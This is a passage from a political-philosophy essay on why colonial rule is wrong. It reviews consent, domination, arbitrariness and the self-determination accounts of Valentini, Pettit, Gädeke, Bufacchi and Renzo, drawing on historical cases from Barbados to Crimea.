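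A political community's will consists of rules of this kind. Its constitution, written or not, sets out who decides and how, and its members accept the outcome as the community's decision. Sweden disrespects the Canadians who accept these procedures when it takes over Canada without using them. This account avoids the dilemma because the group's decision matters, but the victims are individuals. It also explains why governing Canada well afterwards makes no difference.

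But Valentini thinks both interests protect only communities that are reasonably just, and that many colonised peoples probably were not. She cites research on human sacrifice in pre-colonial West Africa, and adds that the colonisers were probably not reasonably just either. She concludes that many actual cases of colonisation, and perhaps all of them, did not involve this wrong.

That conclusion depends on a demanding standard of justice, which has odd results in other cases. In 1914 Belgium gave some men more votes than others, gave women no vote in national elections, and ruled the Congo. If Belgium was not reasonably just, then on this account a German annexation that year would have involved no procedural wrong against the Belgians. Valentini could lower the standard until Belgium met it, but then many of the societies that Europeans conquered would meet it too.

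Valentini's account of disrespect does not seem to need the restriction. Jumping a queue is rude even in a dictatorship, because the queuing rule itself is compatible with justice. Similarly, a kingdom that kept slaves might also have had village councils that shared out grazing land by a fair and familiar procedure. A colonial officer who overruled such a council broke a rule its members accepted and had good reason to accept. She might answer that a takeover breaks the rules that settle who governs the whole society, and that these were often unjust. But colonial governments rarely stopped at replacing the king. If her account is applied to one rule at a time, it implies that colonial rulers showed disrespect throughout colonial history.

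### The ruled taken together

Valentini also holds that a takeover cannot be wrong if it makes a society more just, because people have no legitimate interest in preserving an injustice. This reasoning is convincing for the tyrant's officials, but less so for the tyrant's subjects. In her example the subjects want the foreigners to come, but they might instead detest both the tyrant and the foreigners. Wanting to decide for themselves what replaces the tyranny does not require oppressing anyone, so it seems to be a legitimate interest even by her standard. Their refusal of the takeover may therefore matter a good deal, even if the tyrant's refusal does not matter at all.

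This refusal is hard to attribute if it must belong either to each individual or to the organised state. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (van Wietmarschen 2018) argues for a third option, in which the coloniser stands in an unequal relation to the people it rules taken together, as a plurality. Some things are true of people together without being true of any one of them or of an organisation they form. For instance, demonstrators can surround a parliament although no single demonstrator surrounds it and they may have no leader or committee.

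If the wrong is done to people in this way, the anarchist's private refusal does not turn Sweden into a colonial power, and the tyrant's officials cannot speak for the subjects they oppress. The view also applies to peoples who had no state and perhaps no way of acting collectively. Weltman counts van Wietmarschen among those who defend the claim that colonialism is wrong in itself.

Van Wietmarschen accepts that the proposal raises new questions about what the wrong is. For example, if six in ten of the ruled welcome the coloniser and four in ten do not, it is unclear whether the coloniser wrongs all of them, some of them or nobody. They could vote on the matter, but they would need a procedure for deciding together, which takes them some way towards being a group agent again. A normative individualist will also ask why the relation between a coloniser and a plurality matters, unless each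 person in the plurality has some stake in it. Renzo later tried to identify that stake.

### Condemning colonialism in practice

Weltman approaches the question from cosmopolitanism, the view that moral concern and duties do not stop at borders. Colonialism is an embarrassing problem for cosmopolitans because their principles can seem to justify it. If everyone's rights matter equally, it may seem right to enforce them abroad, as civilising missions claimed to do. And if borders should be open, large numbers of people may move into a country and take control of it, as settlers did. Many cosmopolitans therefore add a principle that rules colonialism out, such as Ypi's demand for equal and reciprocal association or a right of self-determination.

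Weltman thinks they should do without one. On the view he calls cosmopolitan instrumentalism, colonialism is wrong when and because its results are unjust. The American political theorist Charles Beitz took a similar position in 1979. As Weltman explains it, Beitz thought a colony has a right to independence only if independence would reduce injustice. The historical record makes it easy to conclude that real empires were wrong, whether a cosmopolitan cares most about equal shares, freedom from oppression or the chance to meet basic needs.

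Weltman counts any takeover of a distinct group without its consent as colonialism, so he can point to imaginary cases that seem acceptable. People whose country climate change has made uninhabitable might peacefully seize the Isle of Wight after Britain, their former coloniser, refuses to let them in. Other countries might take control of the United States to stop a dictatorship there from committing genocide. He even imagines Canada annexing the United States without bloodshed and bringing it universal health care and better gun laws, and he sees no objection in principle.

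Someone who thinks colonialism is always a pro tanto wrong can accept the first two verdicts, because stopping a genocide would justify many acts that are still pro tanto wrong. These examples therefore refute only the stronger claim that colonialism is never permissible, which Ypi does not make. The Canadian annexation is a better test because it involves no emergency, and many people will think the Americans should have had a say.

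Weltman also argues that Ypi's theory cannot explain why cosmopolitans should think colonial rule wrong in itself. If the United States had made Hawaii a state and its people equal citizens on the day it took the islands, the institutions would have been equal from the start. Ypi could then object only that the Hawaiians were forced into them. Her comparison with a second arranged marriage supports this reading, since the new husband's good qualities make no difference to the wrong. Weltman concludes that her objection depends on a right not to be forced into a political association, however well designed. That is a right of self-determination, and he thinks cosmopolitans cannot accept one strong enough to support the objection.

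- *Immigration.* A people entitled to choose its political associates can apparently keep foreigners out.
- *Redistribution.* A rich people could refuse to share its wealth with poor ones.
- *Secession.* A rich region could leave its state in order to stop paying taxes to it.

He is probably right about Ypi, but a cosmopolitan who recognises a right of self-determination has to give up less than he suggests. A political party that must accept anyone who applies to join still has a legitimate complaint if a rival party appoints its leader. Similarly, a people could have a right not to be ruled by outsiders without having a right to keep them out. A people can also govern itself without keeping all of its money, just as individuals who run their own lives still pay taxes. The right of self-determination does conflict with cosmopolitanism if it defeats every competing claim, but if it can be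 outweighed, a cosmopolitan can recognise it and still tax the rich country.

Weltman claims Stilz as an ally because she allows foreigners to govern temporarily where a people cannot yet sustain just institutions, though in 2026 he listed her among those who think colonialism wrong in itself. He also quotes the Indian National Congress's 1930 declaration of *Purna Swaraj*, or complete self-rule, which accused Britain of exploiting the masses and ruining the country. He reads this as a complaint largely about effects. But the declaration says that British rule had "not only deprived the Indian people of their freedom" but also exploited them. The Congress named the loss of freedom as a separate injury, and it demanded independence, not just an end to exploitation.

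### States that colonisation made

*Colonialism Is Per Se Wrong Only if Colonialism Is Not Per Se Wrong*, another paper Weltman published in 2024, concerns supersession, the idea that an injustice can cease to be one as circumstances change. For example, if someone seizes a neighbour's well and a drought later leaves it as the only water in the district, the owner may have to share it anyway. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that the injustice of taking indigenous land could be superseded in a similar way.

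This is the puzzle that Weltman raised against Nine with the example of Germany and Guatemala, and it affects other theories too. If Brazil's institutions are now entitled to be left alone, although nobody has put right the Portuguese conquest that led to them, colonisation can eventually produce legitimate rule. If they are not, it is unclear what a new coloniser would be violating. So anyone who condemns a new colonisation on these grounds seems to have to accept that the last one can have led to legitimate rule.

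Weltman takes this as a reason to stop appealing to the past. A cosmopolitan instrumentalist can ask whether colonising Brazil would make the world more or less just, and can condemn the plan without deciding whether the Portuguese conquest has become legitimate over time.

The puzzle is a smaller problem for a theory about how colonial rule begins. Many legal systems let a squatter become the owner of land after enough years, even though trespass is unlawful on the first day. Similarly, every conquest could be wrong when it happens even though people later build something on it that others must respect. Someone who holds that colonial rule is wrong for as long as it lasts can reply that Brazil is no longer a colony, but would add that its indigenous peoples may still have a complaint of the same kind against the Brazilian state.

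The other half of the puzzle also applies much better to some countries than to others. In Brazil, Australia and the United States, most of those who now govern are not descended from the people who lost the land, so it makes sense to ask how they acquired the right to keep others out. In India and Nigeria, the colonised took over the government. Britain drew their borders, but hardly anyone would say that Indians have a weaker claim against a new coloniser because Britain has not yet made amends.

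### Would a rule against takeovers explain the intuition?

Anyone who thinks the Swedish takeover is harmless has to explain why it seems wrong. Moore, in a passage that Weltman quotes, objects that this kind of view "cannot explain our deep intuition that colonial rule invariably wrongs those subjected to it". Weltman answers that, given colonialism's history of atrocities, we should expect it to look worse than it would be without them. Valentini's more specific explanation is that people are judging an imaginary, nonviolent takeover by a blanket rule that is sensible because real takeovers are usually violent.

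We can test Valentini's explanation on takeovers that have never been dangerous. Suppose that the larger of two chess clubs in a town absorbs the smaller one without asking. Everyone keeps the same rights, and the new rooms are warmer. The members of the smaller club would probably still be annoyed, and with some reason. A defender could reply that we learn early in life to be wary of anyone who takes charge uninvited. But a rule that covers both empires and chess clubs does little to predict violence. Valentini's own account of disrespect handles the case better, since the larger club ignored the smaller one's way of making decisions.

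If the intuition is only a response to danger, it should also fade once the danger has gone, just as a driver who waits at a red light in an empty desert soon feels more foolish than virtuous. Valentini admits that some readers will stay uneasy about Canada even when they take the peaceful description at face value. Their unease is only weak evidence against her explanation, because people may accept a description for the sake of argument without quite believing it. The history of conquest probably explains why annexing a country seems much graver than absorbing a club, but it does not explain why absorbing the club seems wrong at all.

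The unease is more puzzling because Canadians outnumber Swedes by almost four to one. In a union where everyone has an equal say, they could win any vote on which they agreed, including a vote to dissolve it, whereas the Libyans in Stilz's example would be a small minority in their union with France. If the Canadians have lost anything beyond the courtesy of being asked, it must be because Sweden, having taken the country once without their agreement, could ignore the result of a vote.

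## Domination by a power the ruled do not control, 2010 to 2017

If Sweden could ignore a Canadian vote to leave the union, it would have power over the Canadians even if it always did as they wished. On the republican view of freedom, merely holding such power over people wrongs them. The republican tradition goes back to ancient Rome, where a free person was someone without a master. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive it with his book *Republicanism* (1997).

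Republicans explain their view with the example of a slave whose master is kind. The master lets him choose his work, marry whom he likes and keep what he earns, and never gives him an order. Unlike the master in Valentini's example, this one leaves the decisions to the slave. Republicans think the slave is still unfree, because he does everything with his master's permission and could do nothing if the master changed his mind. If freedom were only the absence of interference, he would be as free as anyone else in town. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, meaning that the master can interfere arbitrarily in his choices, whether or not he ever does.

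Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, finds in Pettit's work three complaints that a dominated person could make. First, he has fewer choices than a free man. Second, he cannot be sure what his master will do, so he is likely to flatter his master and avoid annoying him. Third, he loses his standing among other people, because nobody can tell whether he means it when he praises his master, so nobody has to take his opinion seriously. Pettit thinks this loss of standing is the worst part of domination, and it occurs even under a kind master.

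### From persons to peoples

Indirect rule in a princely state such as Hyderabad could look a lot like the rule of the kindly master. A republican would ask what the British could have done there, however little they did. In 1875 they deposed the ruler of Baroda, another princely state, although the commission they had appointed could not agree on whether he had tried to poison their representative. Other princes had to govern with that example in mind.

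Pettit extended his theory to such cases in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). He argued that the international order should give each people a collective version of the freedom a person has when he has no master. He reasoned that an outsider who controls what people do together as a state also controls the individuals who make up that state. In "The Globalized Republican Ideal" (2016), he added that international agencies and multinational corporations, as well as other states, can dominate a people.

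But Pettit gives this protection only to states that represent their people. To qualify, a state must provide basic services, and its citizens must have some control over it through elections, public challenge and ways of holding officials to account. He relaxes the condition a little for governments that are undemocratic but not oppressive. He thinks it would be "madness" to protect an oppressive state from outside control as a matter of principle, because that could license the state to murder its own people.

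The princely states were hardly representative, so Pettit's theory seems to give them no claim against the British. The same would be true of much of pre-colonial Africa and Asia, as it was under Buchanan's and Valentini's standards of justice. Yet Pettit also says that every people has a claim against outside domination, however its state is organised. Gädeke asks how both can be true, since it is hard to see how an outsider could dominate a state without dominating the people who live in it.

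### What it takes to dominate a people

Gädeke begins with what it means to dominate a group, building on List and Pettit's work on how groups decide. She rejects the view that groups are just individuals, which would mean that only individuals can be dominated. She also rejects the view that a group has a mind independent of its members.

Suppose a village council will dig a well if, and only if, the village needs one and can afford it. Asha thinks both conditions hold. Bipin thinks the village can afford a well but does not need it, and Chitra thinks the village needs a well but cannot afford it. Most members therefore believe the village needs a well, and most believe it can afford one, but two of the three oppose digging. To be consistent, the council must either dig a well most of its members oppose or reject the majority view on whether the village needs a well or can afford one. A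 group that keeps its decisions consistent in this way can form judgements that differ from its members' own, though it does not exist apart from them.

An outsider who controls the council therefore takes away something the three villagers have only together. Gädeke's example is a country that gives up a plan for free health care because it expects more powerful states to disapprove. Each citizen may still be able to make secure plans for her own life, but the citizens have lost their collective power to choose a national health service, which none of them could set up alone. A normative individualist can accept this, because the victims are individuals, whom the outsider dominates as members of a group.

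That explains how an outsider dominates a people that governs itself. A people under a dictator takes no part in the state's decisions, so it is less obvious what an outsider could take from it. Gädeke answers that such a people still has constitutive power, the ability to take control of its institutions and make them its own. She imagines a small country ruled by a brutal dictator, with a far stronger neighbour that can impose its will there. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and try to set up a free government, but they can do only what the neighbour allows. The neighbour dominated the people before the revolution as well as after it, because it could always decide what they were allowed to put in the dictator's place. By the same reasoning, Hyderabad's subjects had a complaint against the British that does not depend on sympathy for their prince.

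Gädeke thinks that a set of individuals has constitutive power only if they already live under common institutions that they could take over. This condition suits a colony like India, whose inhabitants shared a government by 1900, even though the British had built it. They could claim that government without proving that they had been one people before the conquest. The condition works less well for the conquest of societies that had no common institutions, so Gädeke's account explains more easily why colonial rule over them was wrong once it existed than why it was wrong to establish it.

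Gadomski, in *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination*, identifies the people who have a claim more simply. He argues that self-determination is fundamentally a claim against hierarchy between groups, and that the relevant group is whoever feels the pressure of another's power and wants to resist it. This avoids having to find a collective will in a population of millions. But the slave of a kindly master may feel no pressure, and the same could be true of a contented colony. Gädeke's version avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the ruled feel.

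Pettit allows that an outsider might be justified in dominating an oppressive state if this left people there less dominated by their own rulers. Gädeke objects that this effect is very hard to predict. Outside powers often work through local elites and strengthen them, and even a repressive government may protect its citizens in some ways, for example by keeping the currency stable. She also asks who should judge whether the exchange is worthwhile. If the powerful state decides for itself, it is already exercising the kind of power it has to justify, and the people do not control that power, however good the state's reasons are. Intervention under common international institutions would be different, because the intervening state would no longer act at its own discretion.

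The domination account is a good answer to Mill, who let Britain judge whether its rule was improving India. It shows that a benevolent purpose does not make power any less dominating, though stopping a massacre might still outweigh the wrong of domination.

### Arbitrary power in the Caribbean

Republicans usually argue from cases without violence, but Bufacchi (2017), in *Colonialism, Injustice, and Arbitrariness*, argues from some of the most violent cases. He complains that Moore, Ypi and Valentini mention colonialism's brutality but leave it out when they explain what made colonialism wrong. He thinks the violence reveals what kind of power the colonisers had.

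Bufacchi's evidence comes mainly from the English sugar colonies of the seventeenth century. In 1661 the Barbados assembly passed a slave law acknowledging that slaves needed protection from the "Arbitrary, cruell and outrageous wills" of bad masters. In practice a master could still punish a slave to death and face only a fine, which he could easily evade. A 1675 law in the Leeward Islands tried to make owners pay compensation for slaves they had killed "frivolously". Thomas Thistlewood, who lived in Jamaica from 1750 to 1786 as an overseer and then a landowner, described in his diaries the tortures he devised for slaves who stole food, and his sexual exploitation of 138 enslaved women. The historian Trevor Burnard, whom Bufacchi follows, argues that this violence was essential to the system because white men were a small minority and kept control by showing that they could do as they pleased.

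Bufacchi concedes that extreme violence is a contingent feature of colonialism, since many other injustices involve it. But he holds that the arbitrary power behind the violence is inherent in colonial rule and makes its injustice distinctive. He offers Ypi this argument as a reply to Valentini. The wrong would then lie in the arbitrariness of colonial laws, and Ypi would no longer need to rest her case on a lack of consent, which colonial rule shares with many ordinary states.

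The evidence supports the link between violence and power better than it supports the claim that colonial rule was distinctive. Virginian planters had much the same power over their slaves after American independence as before it. Bufacchi answers that slavery was always part of the colonial project, and that indigenous people suffered similar treatment. The Taino of Jamaica had almost all died by the time the English arrived, many of them from overwork or cruelty under the Spanish. But this shows only that colonisers had arbitrary power over the people they ruled. Dictators have the same power over their own people, yet Bufacchi compares colonial violence with violence in democracies, which is the easier comparison. At most he has identified a wrong that is present in every colonial case but also in many others.

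He also uses "arbitrary" to describe a master's whims, an invader's unpredictable choice of which territory to seize, and power that nothing restrains. These went together in Barbados, but an orderly colony could have one without the others, and then it matters a great deal which one a republican objects to.

### What "arbitrary" means

Bufacchi draws on two definitions. The American political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), calls power arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain it from outside. In 1997 Pettit defined interference as arbitrary if it depends only on the will of the person who interferes. He later wrote of "uncontrolled" power, meaning power that the people subject to it do not control. The definitions give the same result for a slave on a Barbados plantation.

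In a hypothetical colony with an honest civil service, officials win their posts by examination, and a published code sets the land tax at a tenth of the harvest. A collector demands a fifth from a farmer. She goes to court, the judge orders a refund, and the collector loses his job. On Lovett's definition, the collector has no arbitrary power over her, because the courts hold him to rules that everybody knows. On Pettit's definition, she is still subject to arbitrary power, because neither she nor her neighbours had any say in the code or in who became a judge.

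The next year the metropole's parliament raises the tax to a fifth, after proper debate and with a year's notice. The collector still follows the law, but the parliament can rewrite the code whenever it likes, so even on Lovett's definition the arbitrary power has only moved from the district office to the capital. Removing it requires something that binds the parliament too, such as a charter that caps the tax and is enforced by an independent court. Benign colonial rule would then pass Lovett's test.

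Rule under such a charter is still domination on Pettit's definition. The charter protects the farmer, but her people can neither amend it nor choose who enforces it. To end the domination, the metropole would have to give them real control over the government, and then they would no longer be a subordinate people and the rule would no longer be colonial. Colonial rule is therefore wrong in itself on Pettit's definition, but only contingently wrong on Lovett's, because a sufficiently law-bound empire would not dominate anyone. Few real empires were law-bound enough for the difference to matter. In 1919, for example, the government of India gave itself the power to detain suspects without trial, despite opposition from the Indian members of its own legislative council.

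The example of the kindly master helps us choose between the two definitions. Suppose a country passes a slave code that forbids beatings, limits working hours and specifies exactly what a master may order, and its courts fully enforce it. On Lovett's definition, the slave becomes less dominated as the code gets stricter, and a perfect code might end his domination while leaving him a slave. Lovett can say that other things would still be wrong with the slave's position. But someone who thinks the slave's main complaint is that he has a master will prefer Pettit's definition, and will say the same about the farmer.

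Pettit's definition also covers a colony whose subjects are content with its government, though Stilz could hardly object to such a colony. For Pettit, the subjects' support makes no difference, because the government could carry on without it. On this view, the islanders' choice to stay in Bermuda's 1995 vote on independence matters less than whether Britain would have had to let them go. If it would, they had a good deal of control over British rule, whatever they thought of it.

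### When anyone could be a master

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Thomas Simpson have both argued that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody can ever be free. Thirty neighbours acting together could seize a householder's home, even if no single neighbour could. The police might stop thirty, though probably not three thousand, and the police could join in. Institutions work only as long as enough people go along with them, so some group could always override them, however well they are designed. Switzerland's neighbours could likewise overrun it if they all agreed to, so on this view they seem to dominate it, and it becomes hard to say what Switzerland has that a colony lacks.

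Republicans say that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even though the master is very unlikely to interfere, so they cannot reply that the neighbours are very unlikely to attack.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might combine are not yet an agent with the power to act. The master can act on a whim, but the thirty neighbours would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out, and the plan would fail if enough of them refused at any point. Until they organise, nobody can take the house at will.

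This seems enough for the colonial case. A metropole did not have to assemble a coalition to interfere in a colony, because it already had a ministry, a governor and an army there. The objection is more damaging to republicanism as a general theory of freedom, since organisation comes in degrees. A military alliance with a joint command could attack a neighbour far more easily than thirty strangers could raid a house, and it is unclear how easy interference has to be before it counts as domination.

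Gädeke counts an unorganised people as a possible victim of domination because of what it could become, so a critic may ask why an unorganised coalition should not count as a possible dominator for the same reason. She can answer that the people already share institutions that they could take over, while most imaginable coalitions share none. But the majority in a democracy does share institutions, and could use them against a minority. Pettit thinks that elections, courts and public protest can give a minority enough control to prevent this from being domination. That is plausible where majorities change from one issue to the next, but less so for a lasting minority such as the Irish at Westminster.

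Kolodny thinks that the slave's real complaint is about being another person's inferior, and that republicans mistake this for a complaint about exposure to power. The two views are closer than they look, because Pettit puts so much weight on lost standing. Colonial subjects usually had both complaints, since the people who could interfere with them at will also ranked above them. Gadomski leaves open whether his own account needs the idea of arbitrary power at all, since he can object to the hierarchy directly. He adds that in the actual world some imbalance of power, or the near possibility of one, is always present, which he takes as a reason to think that peoples will continue to need a right of self-determination.

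### Annexed provinces and weak neighbours

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reaches a similar verdict on benign rule from Kant's theory of law. Most discussions of Kant and empire start from his remarks on the trading companies, but Ripstein is interested in the legal position of a colony. Khurana, in *Kant and Colonialism*, a review of the volume in which Ripstein's essay appeared in 2014, sets out the three wrongs he finds in Kant:

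- Conquest acquires territory by force, and is wrong for the same reason as aggressive war.
- The status of a colony is wrong even if the metropole won the territory in a war of self-defence, because one nation goes on ruling another whose people cannot govern themselves through their own institutions.
- Governing a colony for the colonisers' private ends violates the standard that colonial rule sets for itself, since it claims to act on behalf of the inhabitants.

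The honest civil service does not govern for private ends. If the metropole had acquired the colony in a defensive war, it would not be guilty of wrongful conquest either. Ripstein and Pettit agree that the metropole would still be keeping the inhabitants in the status of a colony, as "passive citizens" who live under laws they have no share in making.

Ripstein and Pettit differ over annexation. On Ripstein's reading, annexing a territory would be better than keeping it as a colony, because its inhabitants would at least become full members of the enlarged state. He can therefore identify a wrong in colonial rule that the seizure of Crimea does not share, which Renzo could not find in Ypi's account. Pettit's view is less clear, because the Libyans in Stilz's example would share control of the union with everyone else, but a French majority could always override them.

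The Kantian account also limits what the colonised may do about colonial rule. Kant held that territory acquired in an unjust war can become the conqueror's by right once the parties make peace, and that subjects must not rebel against a state, however it began. Anthony Pagden, another contributor to the volume, thinks this seems to rule out any struggle for independence. The complaint about domination has no such limit, because a master's power remains just as objectionable however long it lasts.

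But powerful countries also dominate countries they have not colonized. Before American troops left Cuba in 1902, the United States had Cuba write an American right to intervene into its constitution. The United States used that right in 1906 and governed the island for more than two years. In 1904 no American official was governing Cuba, but because Washington could still intervene, Cubans were in much the same position as the slave of a kindly master. A republican must therefore judge their situation as he judges Hyderabad's.

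He could point to differences of degree. A metropole can interfere in almost everything through offices it already staffs, whereas a great power usually has to threaten, blockade or invade, and each of these has drawbacks for it. The Cuban case suggests that those drawbacks can be quite small. Domination therefore fits what the political theorist Duncan Ivison calls imperialism, a relation in which one state can impose on another, directly or indirectly, in ways that affect its most important interests. Domination is present in every colony but is not unique to colonies, and the objection to it would also apply to an AI hegemon that never used its lead.

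Many anticolonial leaders would have seen this as an advantage. Gadomski relies on Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), a history of African and Caribbean thinkers and politicians who believed that independence alone would leave their countries subordinate. Besides independence, they wanted regional federations, more economic power, and a more equal say in international bodies. The idea of domination explains why, and it also accounts for complaints about the CFA franc. Gädeke proposes a similar remedy. She would recognise every state as sovereign but also have states join common institutions that restrain the strong, even though members would give up some exclusive control over their own affairs.

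A drawback of the account is that it barely explains why being a colony was worse than living beside a domineering neighbour. Cubans in 1904 had to consider how the United States would react, but their own congress made their laws, and a Cuban who disliked a law could blame other Cubans for it. Indians that year lived under a penal code that a British official, Thomas Macaulay, had drafted in the 1830s.

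## Taking over a people's authorship of its laws, from 2019

Renzo holds that colonisers take over a people's collective decisions. The people still has laws and policies but is no longer their author. On this view, Indians in 1904 had a complaint that Cubans did not.

Renzo comes to this view after trying to repair Ypi's. Since her emphasis on consent seems to condemn ordinary states too, he suggests asking whether people live under an authority against their will. Most Algerians rejected membership of the French political community, while most French citizens endorsed theirs by taking part in its institutions. This test separates a colony from an ordinary state, but Renzo thinks it is still too broad because it also covers Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. Officially, 96.77 per cent of Crimean voters chose to join Russia, but they voted after Russian troops had secured the peninsula,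 and Renzo accepts the general view that the result is unreliable. He thinks we would not call the annexation colonialism, and adds that no commentator had done so. If forced association is also present in Crimea, it cannot be what is distinctively wrong with colonial rule.

### Was the annexation of Crimea colonial?

Renzo was wrong about the commentators. In *Crimean Tatars’ Postcolonial Condition and Strategies of Cultural Decolonization in Mainland Ukraine*, published the same year, Charron (2019) wrote that Russia had "again recolonized" Crimea and its indigenous people, the Crimean Tatars. The Russian Empire first annexed Crimea in 1783, and war and Slavic settlement later drove many Tatars out. In 1944 the Soviet government deported the rest, mostly to Uzbekistan, and tens of thousands died on the way.

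Many more writers have described Russia's actions as colonial since it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In *The Postcolonial Moment in Russia’s War Against Ukraine*, Mälksoo (2022) calls the invasion an imperial war that rests on denying Ukrainians' right to exist as an independent nation. The historian Timothy Snyder called it a colonial war, and told Democracy Now! that colonialism has always involved denying that another people or state is real. E-International Relations' *Russia’s Status as a Colonial Power* points to Russians who have moved to the ruined city of Mariupol for its climate and cheap property.

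These writers do not all use "colonial" in Renzo's sense. In *Russia's war in Ukraine will be seen as colonial war*, an interview with Bendas (2023), Snyder said that Russia meant to conquer, dominate, displace and exploit, all of which a country can do by annexation. Mälksoo notes that scholars still dispute whether the label "postcolonial" suits the former Soviet republics. But the older reluctance to call Russia colonial is not good evidence against the label either. E-International Relations traces it partly to the campaigns of the 1950s and 1960s, which concentrated on overseas territories, and partly to the habit of associating colonialism with rule over people of another colour. Weltman describes colonialism as "annexation with an ocean in between" and sees no deep difference between the two.

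This weakens Renzo's objection to Ypi, who can now reply that Crimea is a colonial case and that her account is right to include it. A better example for Renzo would be Germany's taking of Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871, over the protests of the region's elected deputies, which few people would call colonial. His own theory does not depend on the example. It may matter whether a conqueror absorbs a people into its own state or rules them separately, whatever we call each practice.

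### Deciding together

Renzo needs an account of what it means for a people to govern itself in order to explain what a conquered people loses. Some philosophers, including Stilz, think a group acts as one when its members intend to play their parts in a joint activity. Others think the group needs a procedure, such as voting, that combines its members' choices. Renzo takes no side. On both views, the members must keep their institutions going and understand that they are taking part in a shared activity. He thinks they need not do so democratically, and that within limits a society might decide by following a religious leader. His theory can therefore cover peoples who held no elections, which include most of those that Europeans conquered.

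To show why making decisions together matters, Renzo gives the example of an outsider who tells a couple how to bring up their children. The father has an interest in choosing his own career, and a separate interest in deciding with his wife how their children are schooled. Citizens have a similar interest in deciding together how to run their country, even when they lose the vote.

Renzo also uses the example to answer Valentini, who asked whether colonial rule wrongs individuals or the group they form. He says it wrongs both. The outsider wrongs the family, which just means that he wrongs each of the parents. The parents' interest is in making a decision together, so the same interest among citizens does not give each of them a veto.

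But only people who are committed to deciding together have this interest. Renzo accepts that some French citizens lack this commitment, and he does not count them as members of the French political community, even if they have a duty to obey its laws. A foreign power that colonised France could still wrong these citizens by killing or enslaving them, but not by taking over French law-making.

That seems acceptable when it concerns a few loners. It is more troubling if whole districts stop caring, as people might after sixty years in which their political views made no difference. Renzo can object if the rulers manipulated them into indifference, but he seems to have no objection on their behalf if they lost the habit of thinking about government as something they did together, even though foreign rule caused the loss.

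### Coma, hypnosis and threat

A group can act as a single agent and still not govern itself, so Renzo sets two conditions for self-determination. A person meets the agency condition if she can deliberate, decide and act, which someone in a coma cannot do. She meets the authorship condition if what she does reflects her own decisions. Someone under hypnosis fails this second condition because, although she acts intentionally, she carries out the hypnotist's decisions.

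Renzo compares annexation to putting someone in a coma. After 2014 Crimeans could no longer take part in governing Ukraine, and could take part in politics, if at all, only as part of Russia. When a state annexes a whole country, that country no longer exists as a body that can make decisions. Colonial rule is more like hypnosis. The colony remains a distinct community with its own laws and taxes, and its inhabitants keep its institutions running, but the colonisers decide what those institutions do.

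Renzo also separates both from coercion. Suppose a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe at work. The man's choice is terrible, but he makes it himself, and if he refused and the children died, other people could blame him as well as the robber. If the robber hypnotises him instead, he can't be blamed, because he never decides anything. Similarly, a country may sign a trade agreement because foreign warships are in its harbour, or accept harsh conditions for a loan it needs to avoid bankruptcy. Renzo thinks such pressure undermines the country's self-determination, but the decision is still its own.

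Renzo can therefore draw the distinction that the domination account could not. Cubans in 1904 made their laws with Washington's likely reaction in mind, just as the man at the safe considers what the robber will do. When the United States took over the island's government in 1906, it began making the decisions itself. On his account, Cuba was under colonial rule from then until the Americans left.

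Saeed objects that annexation violates both conditions and colonial rule only one, so Renzo seems committed to saying that annexation is worse. The coma comparison does suggest this, but it is misleading because someone in a coma can do nothing, whereas the people of an annexed province may come to share in making the larger state's laws. Renzo does not rank the two wrongs, and his account does not require him to.

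Saeed's other objection concerns Algeria, which France formally annexed while keeping most Algerians out of its political community. He contrasts this with Crimea, which Russia annexed to include the population. Renzo could answer that what matters is how people actually lived, and that Algerians were a subject people whatever French law said about the territory.

It is less clear that Algerians formed a group agent that France could control. Renzo requires the members of a self-governing people to be committed to deciding together, but he says that the people of a colony meet the agency condition by obeying the law, paying taxes and cooperating with officials, even reluctantly. An Algerian farmer who paid his taxes to stay out of prison was complying in this way without necessarily being committed to deciding anything with other Algerians. If reluctant compliance is enough, a group agent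 exists wherever people obey a government, but if commitment is also needed, many colonies had no group agent whose decisions the colonisers could take over. Britain, for example, created Nigeria in 1914 by joining two territories that contained hundreds of peoples, and a common Nigerian politics developed only later.

Renzo could look for the agent in the older communities within such colonies. But colonisers often broke these up, and by his own comparison those communities would then be like the person in a coma. The same may be true of the Crimean Tatars. In 2016 Russia banned the Mejlis, their representative body, which on his account looks like an attack on their ability to act as a group. He would then have to call what happened to them annexation, whereas Charron sees it as a return of the colonisation that began in the late eighteenth century.

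The hypnosis comparison has a further weakness. *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels* (Weltman 2019), a reply to Renzo's earlier work on intervention, argues that comparing individual with group self-determination also reveals crucial differences between them. Renzo says he does not assume that the two work in exactly the same way, only that whatever destroys an agent's autonomy does so whether the agent is a person or a group. But someone under hypnosis cannot object, and colonial subjects objected repeatedly, in petitions, strikes and rebellions. Individually, they were like the man at the safe, who knows what he wants and obeys because of the threat, and they had lost the power to decide only as a community.

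A closer parallel may be an adult under a court-appointed guardian. He knows he wants to keep his house, but the guardian can sell it in his name.

### Control with legal authority

A guardian also has legal authority, and Renzo thinks such authority is the second part of the colonial wrong. Suppose a foreign government bribes a country's president or rigs its voting machines often enough to determine many of the country's laws. Renzo does not count this as colonial rule, even though the foreign government controls the country's decisions. The country is still entitled to have the interference stop, and the foreign government owes it an apology and compensation.

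A metropole, by contrast, controls the colony's decisions by exercising legal authority over it. The colony therefore has no legal right against the interference and no claim to an apology. It also loses the power to make treaties, and with it much of its control over what other states owe it. Renzo argues that a people suffers the distinctive wrong of colonialism when another political community controls its decisions and the people has no right against that control.

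Many people will say that conquest cannot give anyone real authority, even if it does under the conqueror's own laws. For them, Renzo offers a second version of the condition, in which the colonisers treat the people as having no right to object although it has one. This version still distinguishes a colony from a country with a bribed president, because the briber has to hide what he does, or at least cannot claim to be entitled to do it.

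This part of the theory helps explain what was wrong with British power over a princely state such as Hyderabad. The British regarded the powers they kept over Hyderabad as theirs by right, even though it would be an exaggeration to say that they wrote its laws.

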